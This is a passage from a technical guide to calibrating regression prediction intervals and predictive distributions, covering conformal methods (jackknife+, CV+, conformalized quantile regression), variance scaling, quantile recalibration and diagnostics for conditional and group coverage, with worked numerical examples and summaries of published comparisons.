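For 200 cases at the 95% level, these are the 10th smallest lower value and the 10th largest upper value. Each side uses α instead of α/2 because Rᵢ is the size of the error without its sign. If all 200 models made the same prediction, the interval would be that prediction plus or minus the 191st smallest error.

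The older jackknife also uses leave-one-out errors but centres the interval on the prediction of one model fitted to all the data, so it doesn't account for how much the prediction changes when a single case is left out. *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* reports a simulation of least squares with 100 training cases and 100 inputs, in which leaving out one case changed the predictions a lot. The older jackknife's 90% intervals covered only about 50% of outcomes. The jackknife+ intervals covered about 90% and were only slightly wider.

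The jackknife+ guarantees average coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 90% for a 95% interval. The factor of 2 comes from a counting argument that compares every pair among the n + 1 cases, including the new one. Each comparison uses a hypothetical model fitted without either case and records which of the two has the larger error. A case is extreme if its error is the larger one in at least (1 − α)(n + 1) of its n comparisons. If the interval misses the new outcome, the new case must be extreme.

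Suppose that s cases are extreme. They form s(s − 1)/2 pairs, and in each pair at least one case does not have the larger error. Each extreme case can be in that position at most α(n + 1) − 1 times, so

s(s − 1)/2 ≤ s(α(n + 1) − 1),

which means that s is less than 2α(n + 1). Under exchangeability, every case is equally likely to be extreme, so the new one is extreme with a probability below 2α.

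*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* also gives an artificial example with coverage close to 1 − 2α, so no proof can remove the factor of 2. In practice, coverage is usually close to 1 − α, and theory supports this for algorithms whose predictions for new cases hardly change when one training case is removed.

CV+ reduces the number of fits. The analyst divides the data into K groups, often 10, and refits the model K times, each time without one group. Each case's error comes from the model that did not train on its group, and the analyst computes the limits as before. Guaranteed coverage falls further, by at most 2(1 − 1/K)/(n/K + 1). With 10 groups and a 95% level, the worst-case coverage is about 88% for 1,000 cases and 81% for 200. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) notes that CV+ typically achieves coverage near or above the nominal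 level.

*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* compared the methods on three real datasets, with 200 training cases, three kinds of model and a target coverage of 90%. The jackknife+ had coverage very close to 90%. Split conformal prediction also covered about the right share, but some of its intervals were much wider. CV+ with 10 groups usually fell between the two in width.

The jackknife+ doesn't always require n separate fits. For least squares, the leverages give the leave-one-out errors from a single fit. For a random forest, the trees that didn't train on a case can provide its leave-one-out prediction. *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap* (2020) extends this shortcut to other ensembles whose members train on random resamples of the data.

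### A 2021 comparison of four kinds of method

Dewolf and colleagues tested how well uncorrected methods of that period performed and how much calibration helped. They compared Bayesian, ensemble, direct-interval and conformal methods at the 90% level on 10 datasets of 135 to 52,397 cases, averaging each result over 50 random splits. For corrected models, they used half of the training data for calibration. The table gives the lowest and highest average coverage across the datasets.

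| Method | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process (8 datasets) | 78.2% to 92.8% | 85.9% to 90.2% |
| Approximate Gaussian process | 89.1% to 97.9% | 89.2% to 90.4% |
| Dropout ensemble, spread only | 30.9% to 96.2% | 89.7% to 91.3% |
| Dropout ensemble with predicted variance | 86.5% to 100% | 90.0% to 90.9% |
| Deep ensemble with predicted variance | 88.4% to 99.5% | 89.3% to 90.9% |
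| Quantile regression network | 80.7% to 99.7% | 89.9% to 90.4% |
| Neural network, point predictions only | – | 89.9% to 90.6% |
| Random forest, point predictions only | – | 89.0% to 91.0% |

A dropout ensemble produces many predictions from one network by switching off random parts of it. Its worst results came from intervals based only on the spread of those predictions, which leaves out the noise in individual outcomes.

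Calibration brought coverage close to 90% for nearly every method. The clear exception was the exact Gaussian process on a naval-engine dataset, at 85.9%. A four-point gap over 50 random splits is too large to be chance, so some step in that calculation probably treated calibration and test cases differently.

The corrected intervals varied much more in usefulness than in coverage. On data from a power plant turbine, the corrected random forest intervals were 19% as wide as an interval that ignored the inputs. On school test results, they were 93% as wide. Both sets of intervals had correct coverage, but the inputs in the school data hardly helped to predict the outcomes.

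Calibration also had a drawback for models whose coverage was already close to the nominal level. On a concrete-strength dataset, it raised the exact Gaussian process's coverage from 88.7% to 90.0% but made its intervals 23% wider. If the errors were normal, the extra coverage would have required intervals only about 4% wider. Most of the remaining increase in width probably came from halving the training set.

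The networks in this comparison had a single hidden layer of 64 units, so the uncorrected results are not a guide to current models.

### When corrected intervals fall short

*PRecover 1.0* (Simm, Beucler and Hoose, 2026) uses conformalized quantile regression in models that estimate the rates of cloud processes, such as the freezing of raindrops, from the variables that a weather simulation normally stores. The paper gives 90% as an example target level, but coverage was 88.09% for rates at one moment and 86.95% for rates accumulated over time.

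Dependence between cases is a likely reason, although the coverage figures can't confirm it. The data come from simulations of only 19 days, one per month, and neighbouring grid cells on the same day share much of their weather. If the calibration and test cases come from different days, the few days used for calibration may not represent the others, however many grid cells they contain. If the calibration days carried only as much information as 100 independent cases, the standard deviation of true coverage at the 90% level would be 3 points, and coverage of 87% would not be unusual.

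Duma, Lamminpää and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty calibration for latent-variable regression models*, estimated properties such as plant traits from spectral measurements. They used 40% of the data for training, 40% for calibration and 20% for testing, and report that their 95% intervals contained 95% of the real test outcomes. Their method gives up the exact coverage guarantee so that the interval width can vary with the inputs. The evidence for its coverage therefore comes from this test rather than the ranking proof.

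### Choosing a correction

The analyst should first check the uncorrected intervals on held-out data. If coverage is already close to the nominal level and data are scarce, setting cases aside for calibration may do more harm, by widening the intervals, than good. Otherwise, the choice of correction method depends mainly on how many cases there are, how long the model takes to fit and how much the noise varies. The case numbers below are rough guides for the 95% level.

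| Situation | Suggested method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 19 cases in total | A lower nominal level, or an assumed error distribution | No finite 95% interval has a guarantee without further assumptions |
| Up to a few hundred cases, fast model | Jackknife+ | Guarantees only 90%, though usually close to 95% |
| Up to a few thousand cases, slower model | CV+ with about 10 groups | Weaker guarantee and often slightly wider intervals than jackknife+ |
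| Ensemble trained on random resamples | Jackknife+-after-bootstrap | Needs enough members that did not train on each case |
| Many cases or an expensive model, similar noise everywhere | Split conformal prediction with absolute errors | Same width for every case |
| Many cases, varying noise, model already predicts a standard deviation | Split conformal prediction with scaled errors | Adapts poorly if the model has memorised its training data |
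| Many cases, varying or skewed noise, level known in advance | Conformalized quantile regression | Needs a quantile model, and a new level usually means retraining |

With 500 to 1,000 independent calibration cases, the last three methods usually have true coverage within about two percentage points of 95%. Further cases are generally more useful for training.

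## Correcting the whole predictive distribution

Conformal prediction, as described so far, sets an interval at one level, but many decisions depend on a different level or on several. Suppose a shop sells an item for $1.99 that costs $1.29 and spoils overnight. Each missed sale loses $0.70 and each unsold item loses $1.29, so the most profitable order is the 35% quantile of demand (0.70/1.99). If the cost falls to $0.50, the best order rises to the 75% quantile. A 95% interval gives neither quantile, so the shop needs a calibrated predictive distribution.

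Kuleshov and colleagues simulated orders for groceries with a five-day shelf life, using the original prices. Average profit per shop was $61,690 with a recalibrated neural network, $60,894 with an ensemble and $60,082 with a network that learned its own dropout rate. This is weak evidence for recalibration, because the comparison has no margin of error and leaves out the uncorrected network.

### Scaling every standard deviation by one factor

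If a model predicts a mean ŷ and a standard deviation σ̂ for each case, the simplest correction multiplies every σ̂ by the same factor s. The analyst calculates s from n calibration cases:

s = √((1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/σ̂ᵢ²).

This is the root mean square of the normalised residuals. It also maximises the likelihood of the calibration outcomes if the errors are normal. Four blood pressure patients are too few in practice but show the calculation:

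| Error (mmHg) | Predicted standard deviation | Normalised residual | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| −10 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The squares average 2.25, so s is 1.5. For a new patient with a predicted fall of 30 mmHg, the standard deviation increases from 4 to 6 mmHg. The 95% interval widens from 22.2–37.8 to 18.2–41.8 mmHg, and the intervals at all other levels widen by the same factor. The prediction of 30 mmHg doesn't change.

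*Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) describes this variance scaling as a kind of temperature scaling, a one-parameter correction for classifiers. Squaring the residuals makes s sensitive to outliers. One normalised residual of 10 among 1,000 otherwise ordinary ones raises s by about 5%.

In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) applied the method to three kinds of network on four imaging datasets. The fitted factors were all above 1, ranging from 1.26 to 3.98, so every network was overconfident. The 90% intervals of one network, which estimated age from hand scans, contained only about 50% of outcomes. Its factor was 2.54, and if a normal model understated its standard deviation by that factor, its 90% intervals would contain 48% of outcomes. After scaling, the 99% intervals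 contained about 99% of outcomes in all experiments, but intervals at lower levels were sometimes too wide.

One factor is enough if two conditions hold:

- The model understates or overstates the standard deviation by the same proportion in every case.
- The normalised residuals are centred on zero and roughly normal.

The analyst can check the first condition by plotting observed against predicted errors, which should give a straight line through zero. A PIT histogram made after scaling checks the second. If the line is straight but doesn't pass through zero, a second parameter can help. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes a version that replaces each variance σ̂² with aσ̂² + b. The constant b can account for noise that the model leaves out. Neither version corrects skewed or heavy-tailed errors, because both keep the predictive distribution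 normal.

### Quantile recalibration

Kuleshov and colleagues proposed a method that can also change the shape. It learns how often outcomes really fall below each stated quantile:

1. Compute the PIT value of every outcome in a calibration set.
2. For each stated probability p, find the share of PIT values that are no larger than p. Call it R(p).
3. Fit an increasing curve through these points. Kuleshov and colleagues recommend isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.
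4. For a new case, replace every predicted probability F(y) with R(F(y)).

To find a corrected quantile, the analyst inverts the curve R. For example, the corrected 95% quantile is the original quantile at the level p where R(p) = 0.95.

Suppose only 800 of 1,000 calibration outcomes fall below their stated 95% quantiles. The stated 95% quantile is then really an 80% quantile, so the correct 95% quantile must lie higher. How much higher depends on the rest of the curve. The table shows a possible curve for a model with normal predictive distributions. The last column applies it to a patient with a predicted mean of 30 mmHg and a standard deviation of 5 mmHg.

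| Stated level p | Observed share R(p) | Original quantile for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30.0 mmHg |
| 80% | 67% | 34.2 mmHg |
| 95% | 80% | 38.2 mmHg |
| 99% | 88% | 41.6 mmHg |
| 99.93% | 95% | 46.1 mmHg |

The corrected 80% and 95% quantiles are 38.2 mmHg and 46.1 mmHg. In this example, multiplying every standard deviation by 1.95 would have the same effect, because the errors are normal and only their scale is wrong. The curve can also correct for a shifted median, skewed errors or heavy tails, which a single factor can't.

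In the example, the corrected 95% quantile is the original 99.93% quantile. But a model that outputs 199 quantiles, like those in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, stops at 99.5%, so the analyst would have to extrapolate. Severe overconfidence can also cause rounding errors. In standard computer arithmetic, any outcome more than about 8.3 stated standard deviations above the mean gets a PIT value of exactly 1, so the curve maps all such outcomes to the same value.

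### Why the tails stay uncertain

The curve needs outcomes in the tails, and small calibration sets have few. With 200 cases, the corrected 99% quantile comes from the second-largest PIT value. For 95% of calibration sets, the share of future outcomes above this quantile is between 0.1% and 2.8%, instead of the intended 1%. Beyond the largest PIT value, the curve has no data. A finite upper limit with guaranteed coverage requires at least 39 calibration cases at the 97.5% level and 199 at the 99.5% level.

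Uncertainty is greater when a user needs every level at once than when they need a single interval. In 5% of calibration sets, the largest error on the curve exceeds about 1.36/√n, which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 cases and about 13 points for 100. Variance scaling is more stable because it uses every case to estimate a single factor, but its tails are only as accurate as the normal assumption.

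Laves and colleagues saw a drawback of flexible corrections on their smallest dataset, which had 600 calibration images. For one network, the average gap between predicted and observed variance was 0.11% before correction, 0.15% after variance scaling and 0.36% after a small neural network learned the correction. However, the more flexible correction seemed to give better prediction intervals on this dataset, so the two measures give different rankings.

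### The first tests

Kuleshov and colleagues tested quantile recalibration in 2018 on eight datasets of 194 to 8,192 cases, averaging over five random splits. The table shows the calibration error (the sum of squared gaps) on the test sets.

| Dataset | Linear regression, before | After | Neural network, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mpg | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.021 |
| auto | 0.175 | 0.029 | 0.205 | 0.017 |
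| crime | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.070 | 0.015 |
| kinematics | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| stocks | 0.163 | 0.052 | 0.183 | 0.024 |
| cpu | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.163 | 0.065 |
| bank | 0.073 | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0.057 |
| wine | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.096 | 0.028 |
| Average | 0.077 | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.030 |

The neural network improved on every dataset, and its average error fell by about three quarters. If the sum runs over ten levels, as in the paper's plots, the typical gap fell from about 11 percentage points to 5.5. Linear regression got slightly worse on two datasets.

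In these experiments, Kuleshov and colleagues fitted the curve to the training set. They saw no significant overfitting but advised using separate data. Using separate data matters more for a network that memorises its training outcomes.

### One curve for every case

Quantile recalibration applies the same curve to every forecast, so it can't widen some intervals by a larger percentage than others. Suppose a model's standard deviations are correct for half of its cases and too small by a factor of two for the rest. Its 95% intervals cover 95% of the first group and 67% of the second. Recalibration makes every interval about 68% wider, which raises average coverage to 95%, but coverage is then 99.9% in the first group and 90% in the second.

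Kuleshov and Deshpande (2022), in *Calibrated and Sharp Uncertainties in Deep Learning via Density Estimation*, make the correction depend on the forecast. They describe each forecast by nine of its quantiles and train a small network to predict the outcome's distribution from them. This can separate the two groups above if their forecasts differ, for instance if the overconfident forecasts are also the widest.

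They compared the methods by average pinball loss on eight datasets. For linear regression, the new method usually reduced the loss slightly, for example from 0.91 to 0.90 on the mpg dataset. On a yacht dataset, the loss fell from 2.37 to 0.35, but the mean absolute error also fell, from 5.96 to 0.90, so most of that gain came from better predictions rather than better uncertainty estimates. For deep ensembles, ordinary quantile recalibration made the loss worse on five of the eight datasets, so a correction that improves calibration on average can still make the forecasts worse overall.

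### The link to conformal prediction

Quantile recalibration has a guarantee much like that of split conformal prediction. *A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2023) proves that a version of quantile recalibration is conformal prediction with the PIT value as the score.

To obtain an upper limit at level τ, conformal prediction sorts the n calibration PIT values, takes the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)τ⌉, and uses the model's original quantile at that value as the limit. Quantile recalibration gives the same limit if its curve R(p) is the number of PIT values no larger than p, divided by n + 1 instead of n. This curve rises by 1/(n + 1) at each PIT value, so it first reaches τ at the value with rank k. A new outcome falls at or below the limit with probability k/(n + 1), which is within 1/(n + 1) of τ.

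Marx, Zhao and colleagues (2022) showed in *Modular Conformal Calibration* that quantile recalibration with a curve made of straight segments has an error of at most 1/(n + 1) at every level, where n is the number of calibration cases. With 1,000 cases, that is 0.1 percentage points. As with conformal intervals, this bound holds on average over possible calibration sets and requires exchangeable data.

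Marx and colleagues also compared the PIT value with other scores on 17 datasets. Ranking normalised residuals avoided the rounding problem and gave 95% intervals with a mean width of 1.77, against 1.85 for PIT values. The choice of model affected width more. Recalibrated networks that predicted ten quantiles gave intervals with a mean width of 1.63, 12% narrower than those from recalibrated networks that predicted a normal distribution.

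### Penalising miscalibration during training

The corrections so far are post-hoc, meaning that they change a finished model. Another approach adds a penalty to the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × miscalibration.

One penalty sorts the PIT values of N training cases and averages the absolute gaps between the i-th smallest value and i/(N + 1), its expected value for a calibrated model. With three PIT values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, the expected values are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The gaps are 0.15, 0.3 and 0.15, so the penalty is 0.2. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce both the usual loss and this penalty. A larger λ, the penalty's weight, shifts the emphasis from the usual loss to calibration.

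This approach needs no separate calibration set, but it measures calibration on the training data, so the network can still be overconfident on new data.

### A comparison on 57 datasets

Dheur and Ben Taieb compared the two approaches in 2023 on 57 tabular datasets, with 135 to 50,000 cases and 3 to 3,611 inputs. They used 65% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation, 15% for calibration and 10% for testing, and repeated this for five random splits. They trained three kinds of network:

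- one that predicts a mixture of three normal distributions and minimises the negative log-likelihood
- the same network, but minimising the CRPS
- one that predicts 64 quantiles.

They first tested the uncorrected networks. The results for the likelihood-trained network are hard to interpret. The paper reports p-values of zero for most of the 57 datasets, but also that the test rejected calibration on only 11 after a correction for multiple testing. These can't both be true, because a p-value of zero stays significant after the correction.

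They then applied eight calibration methods. Four were post-hoc: three versions of quantile recalibration for the mixture networks, and conformalized quantile regression for the quantile network. The other four were penalties. For each dataset, they chose the penalty strength that gave the best calibration on the validation set without raising the CRPS by more than 10%.

Post-hoc methods had significantly lower calibration error than the penalties for all three kinds of network. Dheur and Ben Taieb attribute this to the conformal guarantee. The effect on sharpness and overall scores depended on the network:

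| Network | Penalties | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture, trained on likelihood | Better calibration with little effect on CRPS, likelihood or sharpness | Best calibration, but worse CRPS than with penalties |
| Mixture, trained on CRPS | Better calibration, but two of the penalties gave less sharp forecasts than recalibration | Best calibration, but worse CRPS than with penalties |
| 64 quantiles | Better calibration; one penalty gave sharper forecasts | Best calibration and better CRPS than with penalties, but less sharp |

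The penalties did better on CRPS partly because their CRPS was capped, while the post-hoc methods had no such cap. The paper expresses the differences as Cohen's d, which divides a difference in means by the typical variation between runs. This statistic measures how consistent an improvement is, but not how many percentage points of coverage it adds, so a tiny gain can have a large d if it appears in every run.

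Adding a penalty before a post-hoc correction didn't significantly improve calibration and tended to make the other scores worse. Fitting the correction on held-out cases gave significantly better calibration than fitting it on the training set, but the forecasts were less sharp. Even corrections fitted on the training set tended to give better calibration than the penalties. For probability densities, a smooth correction curve is better than a stepped one, which gives zero density between steps and so makes the negative log-likelihood infinite.

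### Recalibration inside the training loop

A year later, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024), in *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, made recalibration part of training. For each batch of up to 512 training cases, their method

1. computes the PIT values under the current network
2. fits a smooth curve to them and recalibrates the batch's predictive distributions
3. calculates the likelihood of the outcomes under the recalibrated distributions
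4. updates the network to improve that likelihood.

The loss for one case with PIT value Z is

−log f(y) − log r(Z),

where f is the network's predicted density and r is the slope of the curve. The second term rewards uneven PIT values, the opposite of a penalty. The network can therefore be badly calibrated on its own, because it learns to work together with the curve. The batch cases have already influenced the network, so the analyst still has to fit a final curve on held-out data to obtain the conformal guarantee.

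The main analysis left out 13 of the 57 datasets because the ten most common values made up more than half of the outcomes in each. On most of the others, the new method had a better likelihood than ordinary quantile recalibration. Calibration was similar and the CRPS did not differ significantly, but each training step took nearly twice as long. The gain in likelihood was largest for networks that predicted a single normal distribution. With a mixture of ten normals, the improvement over an uncorrected network was no longer significant, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from correcting a distribution shape that is too simple.

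### Calibration for rare outcomes

A newer comparison, *Towards Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Events of Interest via Outcome-Conditional Recalibration* (Wessel and Allen, 2026), supports the view that post-hoc recalibration improves average calibration but not necessarily the overall score. Wessel and Allen also divided the outcomes of benchmark datasets into five ranges and found that quantile recalibration improved overall calibration but left the forecasts severely miscalibrated within the ranges.

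Their remedy is to fit a separate curve for each range. If a forecast gives a 4% chance of an electricity price below zero and a 1% chance of one below −€50, an actual price of −€50 has a PIT value of 0.25 within the negative range. The method then rescales each range's total probability to match how often outcomes fall there.

Wessel and Allen tested this on German electricity prices from 2019 and 2020, refitting each correction every week on the previous 182 days.

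| Correction | CRPS (€/MWh) | Calibration error, all prices | Calibration error, negative prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.65 | 0.0009 | 0.061 |
| Quantile recalibration | 2.67 | 0.0008 | 0.064 |
| Kuleshov and Deshpande's method | 2.78 | 0.0006 | 0.129 |
| Separate curve for each range | 2.70 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |

The uncorrected forecasts were already well calibrated overall and gave negative prices about the right total probability. But they overstated how far below zero prices would fall, and a single curve fitted to all prices didn't correct this. Separate curves reduced the error for negative prices by more than 90%, while the CRPS rose by 2%. However, fitting separate curves leaves little data for negative prices. Prices were negative in 1.9% of hours from 2015 to 2020 and in about 3.4% in 2020, so a 182-day window contains roughly 80 to 150 such hours, and neighbouring hours are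 not independent.

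## Checking and correcting coverage for groups and regions

Suppose a model predicts outcomes for two groups of equal size. Its errors are normal with mean zero, and their standard deviation is 1 in the first group and 3 in the second. If every interval has the same width, average coverage reaches 95% at ±4.93. These intervals cover almost 100% of the first group and 90% of the second.

An analyst who knows the groups can simply set a separate interval width for each. Intervals of ±1.96 in the first group and ±5.88 in the second cover 95% of each group. The mean width also falls from 9.87 to 7.84, because the first group's intervals shrink by more than the second group's grow. Correcting coverage is harder when nobody knows which cases have larger errors, or when the stated coverage should hold for every possible kind of case.

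### Why exact conditional coverage is impossible

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved that no useful method can use a finite number of cases to guarantee coverage at almost every exact input value for every possible data distribution. If no exact input value has a positive probability, as with a weight measured without rounding, any method with this guarantee must issue infinitely long intervals. In Vovk's version, this happens at least 95% of the time for a nominal level of 95%.

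To see why, suppose a tiny range of inputs contains one patient in a million. A dataset of 1,000 patients has a 99.9% chance of including nobody from that range, in which case it looks the same whether outcomes there are ordinary or spread evenly over a length L. If they are spread evenly, an interval with 95% coverage must contain 95% of that length on average, so its expected length is at least 0.95 L. Because the data would almost always look the same, the method must also produce intervals almost that long when outcomes are ordinary. L can be arbitrarily large, so no finite length is enough.

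A weaker guarantee is 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. One way to achieve it is to raise average coverage to 99.5%. Only 0.5% of all outcomes then fall outside their intervals, so even if all these misses occur in one subgroup with a 10% share, its miss rate is 5%. In general, average coverage of 1 − αδ guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every subgroup with a share of at least δ.

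Intervals with 99.5% coverage overall guarantee at least 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can give this guarantee for every distribution with meaningfully shorter intervals. For normal errors with a constant standard deviation, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Extending the guarantee to subgroups with a 1% share requires 99.95% intervals, which are 78% wider than 95% intervals.

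These results leave several possibilities:

- **Repeated input values.** If an exact input value has a positive probability, the analyst can collect many cases with that value and calibrate on them alone.
- **Groups chosen in advance.** Each group then has its own calibration cases, and the ranking argument works within it.
- **A limited family of groups.** Barber and colleagues measure the richness of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can separate in every possible way. For all balls in a space of d inputs, it is d + 1. With n calibration cases, their method gives nearly the best possible widths for its type of interval if the VC dimension is far below δn/log²(n). This condition is demanding. For δ = 0.1 and 10,000 cases, the limit is only about 12, before an unspecified constant.
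- **Assumptions about the distribution.** Lei and Wasserman show that if the distribution changes smoothly with the inputs, coverage can approach the nominal level everywhere as the data grow. A correct linear model with normal errors gives exact conditional coverage even in small samples.

### Coverage in named groups

The first check is to measure coverage separately in groups that matter to users, such as age bands, hospitals or product types. The analyst should choose these groups before seeing which outcomes the intervals miss.

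The second group's 5-point shortfall above is about five standard errors if the group has 500 test cases. With 50 cases, the standard error is 3.1 points, so the same shortfall could easily occur by chance.

Testing many groups creates false alarms. If 20 separate groups have 100 test cases each and all have a true coverage of 95%, the lowest measured coverage still averages about 90.6%. The analyst can use wider confidence intervals or retest the worst group on new cases, as when choosing among many models.

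Some papers average the absolute gaps between each group's coverage and the nominal level. Chance inflates this average too. With 100 cases per group, intervals whose true coverage is 95% in every group still have an expected average gap of 1.7 points. The unweighted average also counts a tiny group as much as a large one.

Checking coverage for one characteristic at a time can miss differences between combinations of characteristics. Suppose coverage is 100% for young women and older men, and 90% for young men and older women. If the four combinations are equally common, coverage is 95% for each sex and each age group.

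### Coverage by interval width

The second check, which needs no predefined groups, is to bin the test cases by interval width, much as for the ENCE, and measure coverage in each bin. Coverage will rise with width if the widths vary too much between cases, and fall if they vary too little.

Suppose the model in the two-group example predicts standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.5 instead of 1 and 3, and the analyst rescales the intervals until average coverage is 95%. The narrower half of the intervals then covers 99.7% of its outcomes, and the wider half covers 90.3%.

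Neither this check nor any measure that correlates coverage with width is informative if all intervals have the same width, as in the original example.

Checking coverage separately for different ranges of the observed outcome is misleading. If outcomes follow a standard normal distribution and the inputs carry no information, the perfect 95% interval is ±1.96. Yet its coverage is 0% among outcomes outside that range and 100% among the rest.

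### Worst-slab coverage

The third check searches for a badly covered region. A slab contains the cases for which a weighted sum of the inputs lies between two limits:

a ≤ v₁x₁ + … + v_d x_d ≤ b.

A slab is a range of values when there is one input, such as an age range, and a band between parallel lines when there are two. Worst-slab coverage is the lowest coverage in any slab that contains at least a share δ of the cases, such as 10%. *Knowing what you know* (2020), which developed the measure, tries 1,000 random sets of weights and finds the limits that give the lowest coverage for each set.

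The search makes even perfect intervals appear to have low coverage, because it picks the slab with the most misses due to chance. The possible error grows with the number of inputs and shrinks as the smallest permitted slab contains more cases.

*Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) avoids this bias by splitting the test data, for example using 25% to find the worst slab and the other 75% to measure its coverage. If the intervals have exact conditional coverage, the measured coverage equals the nominal level on average, whichever slab the search picked. However, with 1,500 test cases and a slab that contains 10% of them, only about 112 cases remain for the measurement, so the standard error of the measured coverage is 2.1 percentage points for 95% intervals. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) adds that measuring coverage on held-out data may hide local failures that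 the measure should detect.

Random weights also work poorly with many inputs. Suppose there are 100 independent inputs with equal variance and only one of them affects coverage. The best of 1,000 random weighted sums has a correlation of only about one third with that input, so no slab isolates the badly covered cases. Slabs also work poorly for categorical inputs.

### The excess risk of the target coverage

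The fourth check, from *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* by Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, trains a classifier to predict from the inputs whether an interval will contain its outcome. If conditional coverage is exact, every outcome has probability 1 − α of falling inside its interval, so no classifier can do better than always predicting 1 − α. If a classifier does better on new cases, conditional coverage is not exact.

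The excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) is the average loss of the constant prediction minus that of the classifier. With squared error, ERT estimates the average squared deviation of conditional coverage from the nominal level. Braun and colleagues recommend L₁-ERT, which estimates the average absolute deviation and needs less data.

For L₁-ERT, the classifier only has to decide whether coverage for a case is above or below the nominal level. Let zᵢ be 1 if outcome i is inside its interval and 0 if it is outside. Let sᵢ be +1 if the classifier predicts coverage above the nominal level and −1 if it predicts coverage below. With m test cases, the estimate is

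L₁-ERT = (1/m) Σ sᵢ (zᵢ − (1 − α)).

Take 500 test cases from each group in the opening example. All 500 outcomes in the first group are inside their intervals, and 450 in the second. If the classifier separates the groups perfectly, the calculation is:

| Group | Predicted side | Outcomes inside | Outcomes outside | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Above 95% | 500 × 0.05 | 0 | 25 |
| Second | Below 95% | 450 × (−0.05) | 50 × 0.95 | 25 |

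The total is 50, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.05. This is correct because coverage in each group is 5 percentage points from the nominal level.

A weaker classifier gives a lower estimate. If it misclassifies a random fifth of each group, the expected estimate falls to 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 3 points. A classifier that guesses at random scores zero on average. No classifier can score above the true deviation on average, so ERT is a lower bound, although chance can push a single estimate above the true value. A value near zero may mean either that coverage is even or that the classifier failed to find the pattern.

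The lower bound holds only if the analyst evaluates the classifier on cases it was not trained on. Suppose perfect 95% intervals miss 5% of outcomes at random, and a flexible classifier memorises which ones. It puts every miss on the "below" side and every other case on the "above" side. L₁-ERT is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5 percentage points, although the true deviation is zero.

Cross-validation prevents this. The analyst splits the test data into five parts, trains the classifier on four, evaluates it on the fifth, and repeats until every part has been used for evaluation. For well-covered data, the estimate has about the same standard error as measured coverage, so it can be slightly negative.

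The analyst can also calculate how much of ERT comes from overcoverage and how much from undercoverage. In the two-group example, each contributes 2.5 points. The classifier's predictions show where the failures are and can roughly estimate coverage for a new case.

### How the checks compare

Braun and colleagues compared these measures on artificial data with eight inputs, of which only the first affected the outcome. The standard deviation of the outcome rose from 0.5 in the middle of that input's range to 2.5 at both ends. They built one set of 90% intervals using split conformal prediction with a constant width, which gives almost 100% coverage in the middle and about 66% at the ends. They built a second set from the true quantiles, so its coverage was 90% everywhere. The table shows the results for 1,500 test cases.

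| Measure | Constant width | True quantiles | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁-ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points | 0 |
| Average gap across clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points | 0 |
| Lowest coverage in any cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% | 90% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% | 90% |

The true average deviation for the constant width was 9.8 points, so ERT detected most of it. The cluster measures missed the failure because the clusters grouped cases that were similar across all eight inputs, so each one mixed cases from the middle and the ends of the only input that mattered. With about 300 cases per cluster, chance alone would produce an average gap of 1.4 points.

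Worst-slab coverage was low for the constant-width intervals, as it should be, but it was almost as low for the perfect intervals because of the search bias described above. More test data helped only slowly. With 5,000 test cases, the cluster measure still gave nearly the same result for both kinds of interval, and even with 50,000, worst-slab coverage was too low for the perfect intervals.

The pattern in this experiment was easy for a classifier to learn, but patterns in real data are harder, and the true deviation is unknown. Because ERT is a lower bound, a classifier that consistently gives a higher value is closer to the truth. Braun and colleagues tested several classifiers on eight large tabular datasets and compared each L₁-ERT value with the highest that any classifier gave at any sample size. On average, TabICL, a tabular foundation model, reached 73% of that highest value, LightGBM,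 which combines many small decision trees, reached 69%, and the cluster method reached 34%. They recommend LightGBM as the default because it took only 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases on an ordinary processor.

### A separate threshold for each group

If the checks show that coverage differs between named groups, the analyst can run split conformal prediction separately in each group. Vovk proved that this guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group if the data are exchangeable. The rule that assigns cases to groups may depend on the training set but not on the calibration set. The analyst can also choose a different nominal level for each group.

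Each group needs as many calibration cases as a whole population would, with a minimum of 19 for a finite 95% interval. With 50 cases, the formula uses the 49th smallest error. Coverage then averages 96.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between calibration sets. If the errors are normally distributed, the intervals are about 9% wider than necessary.

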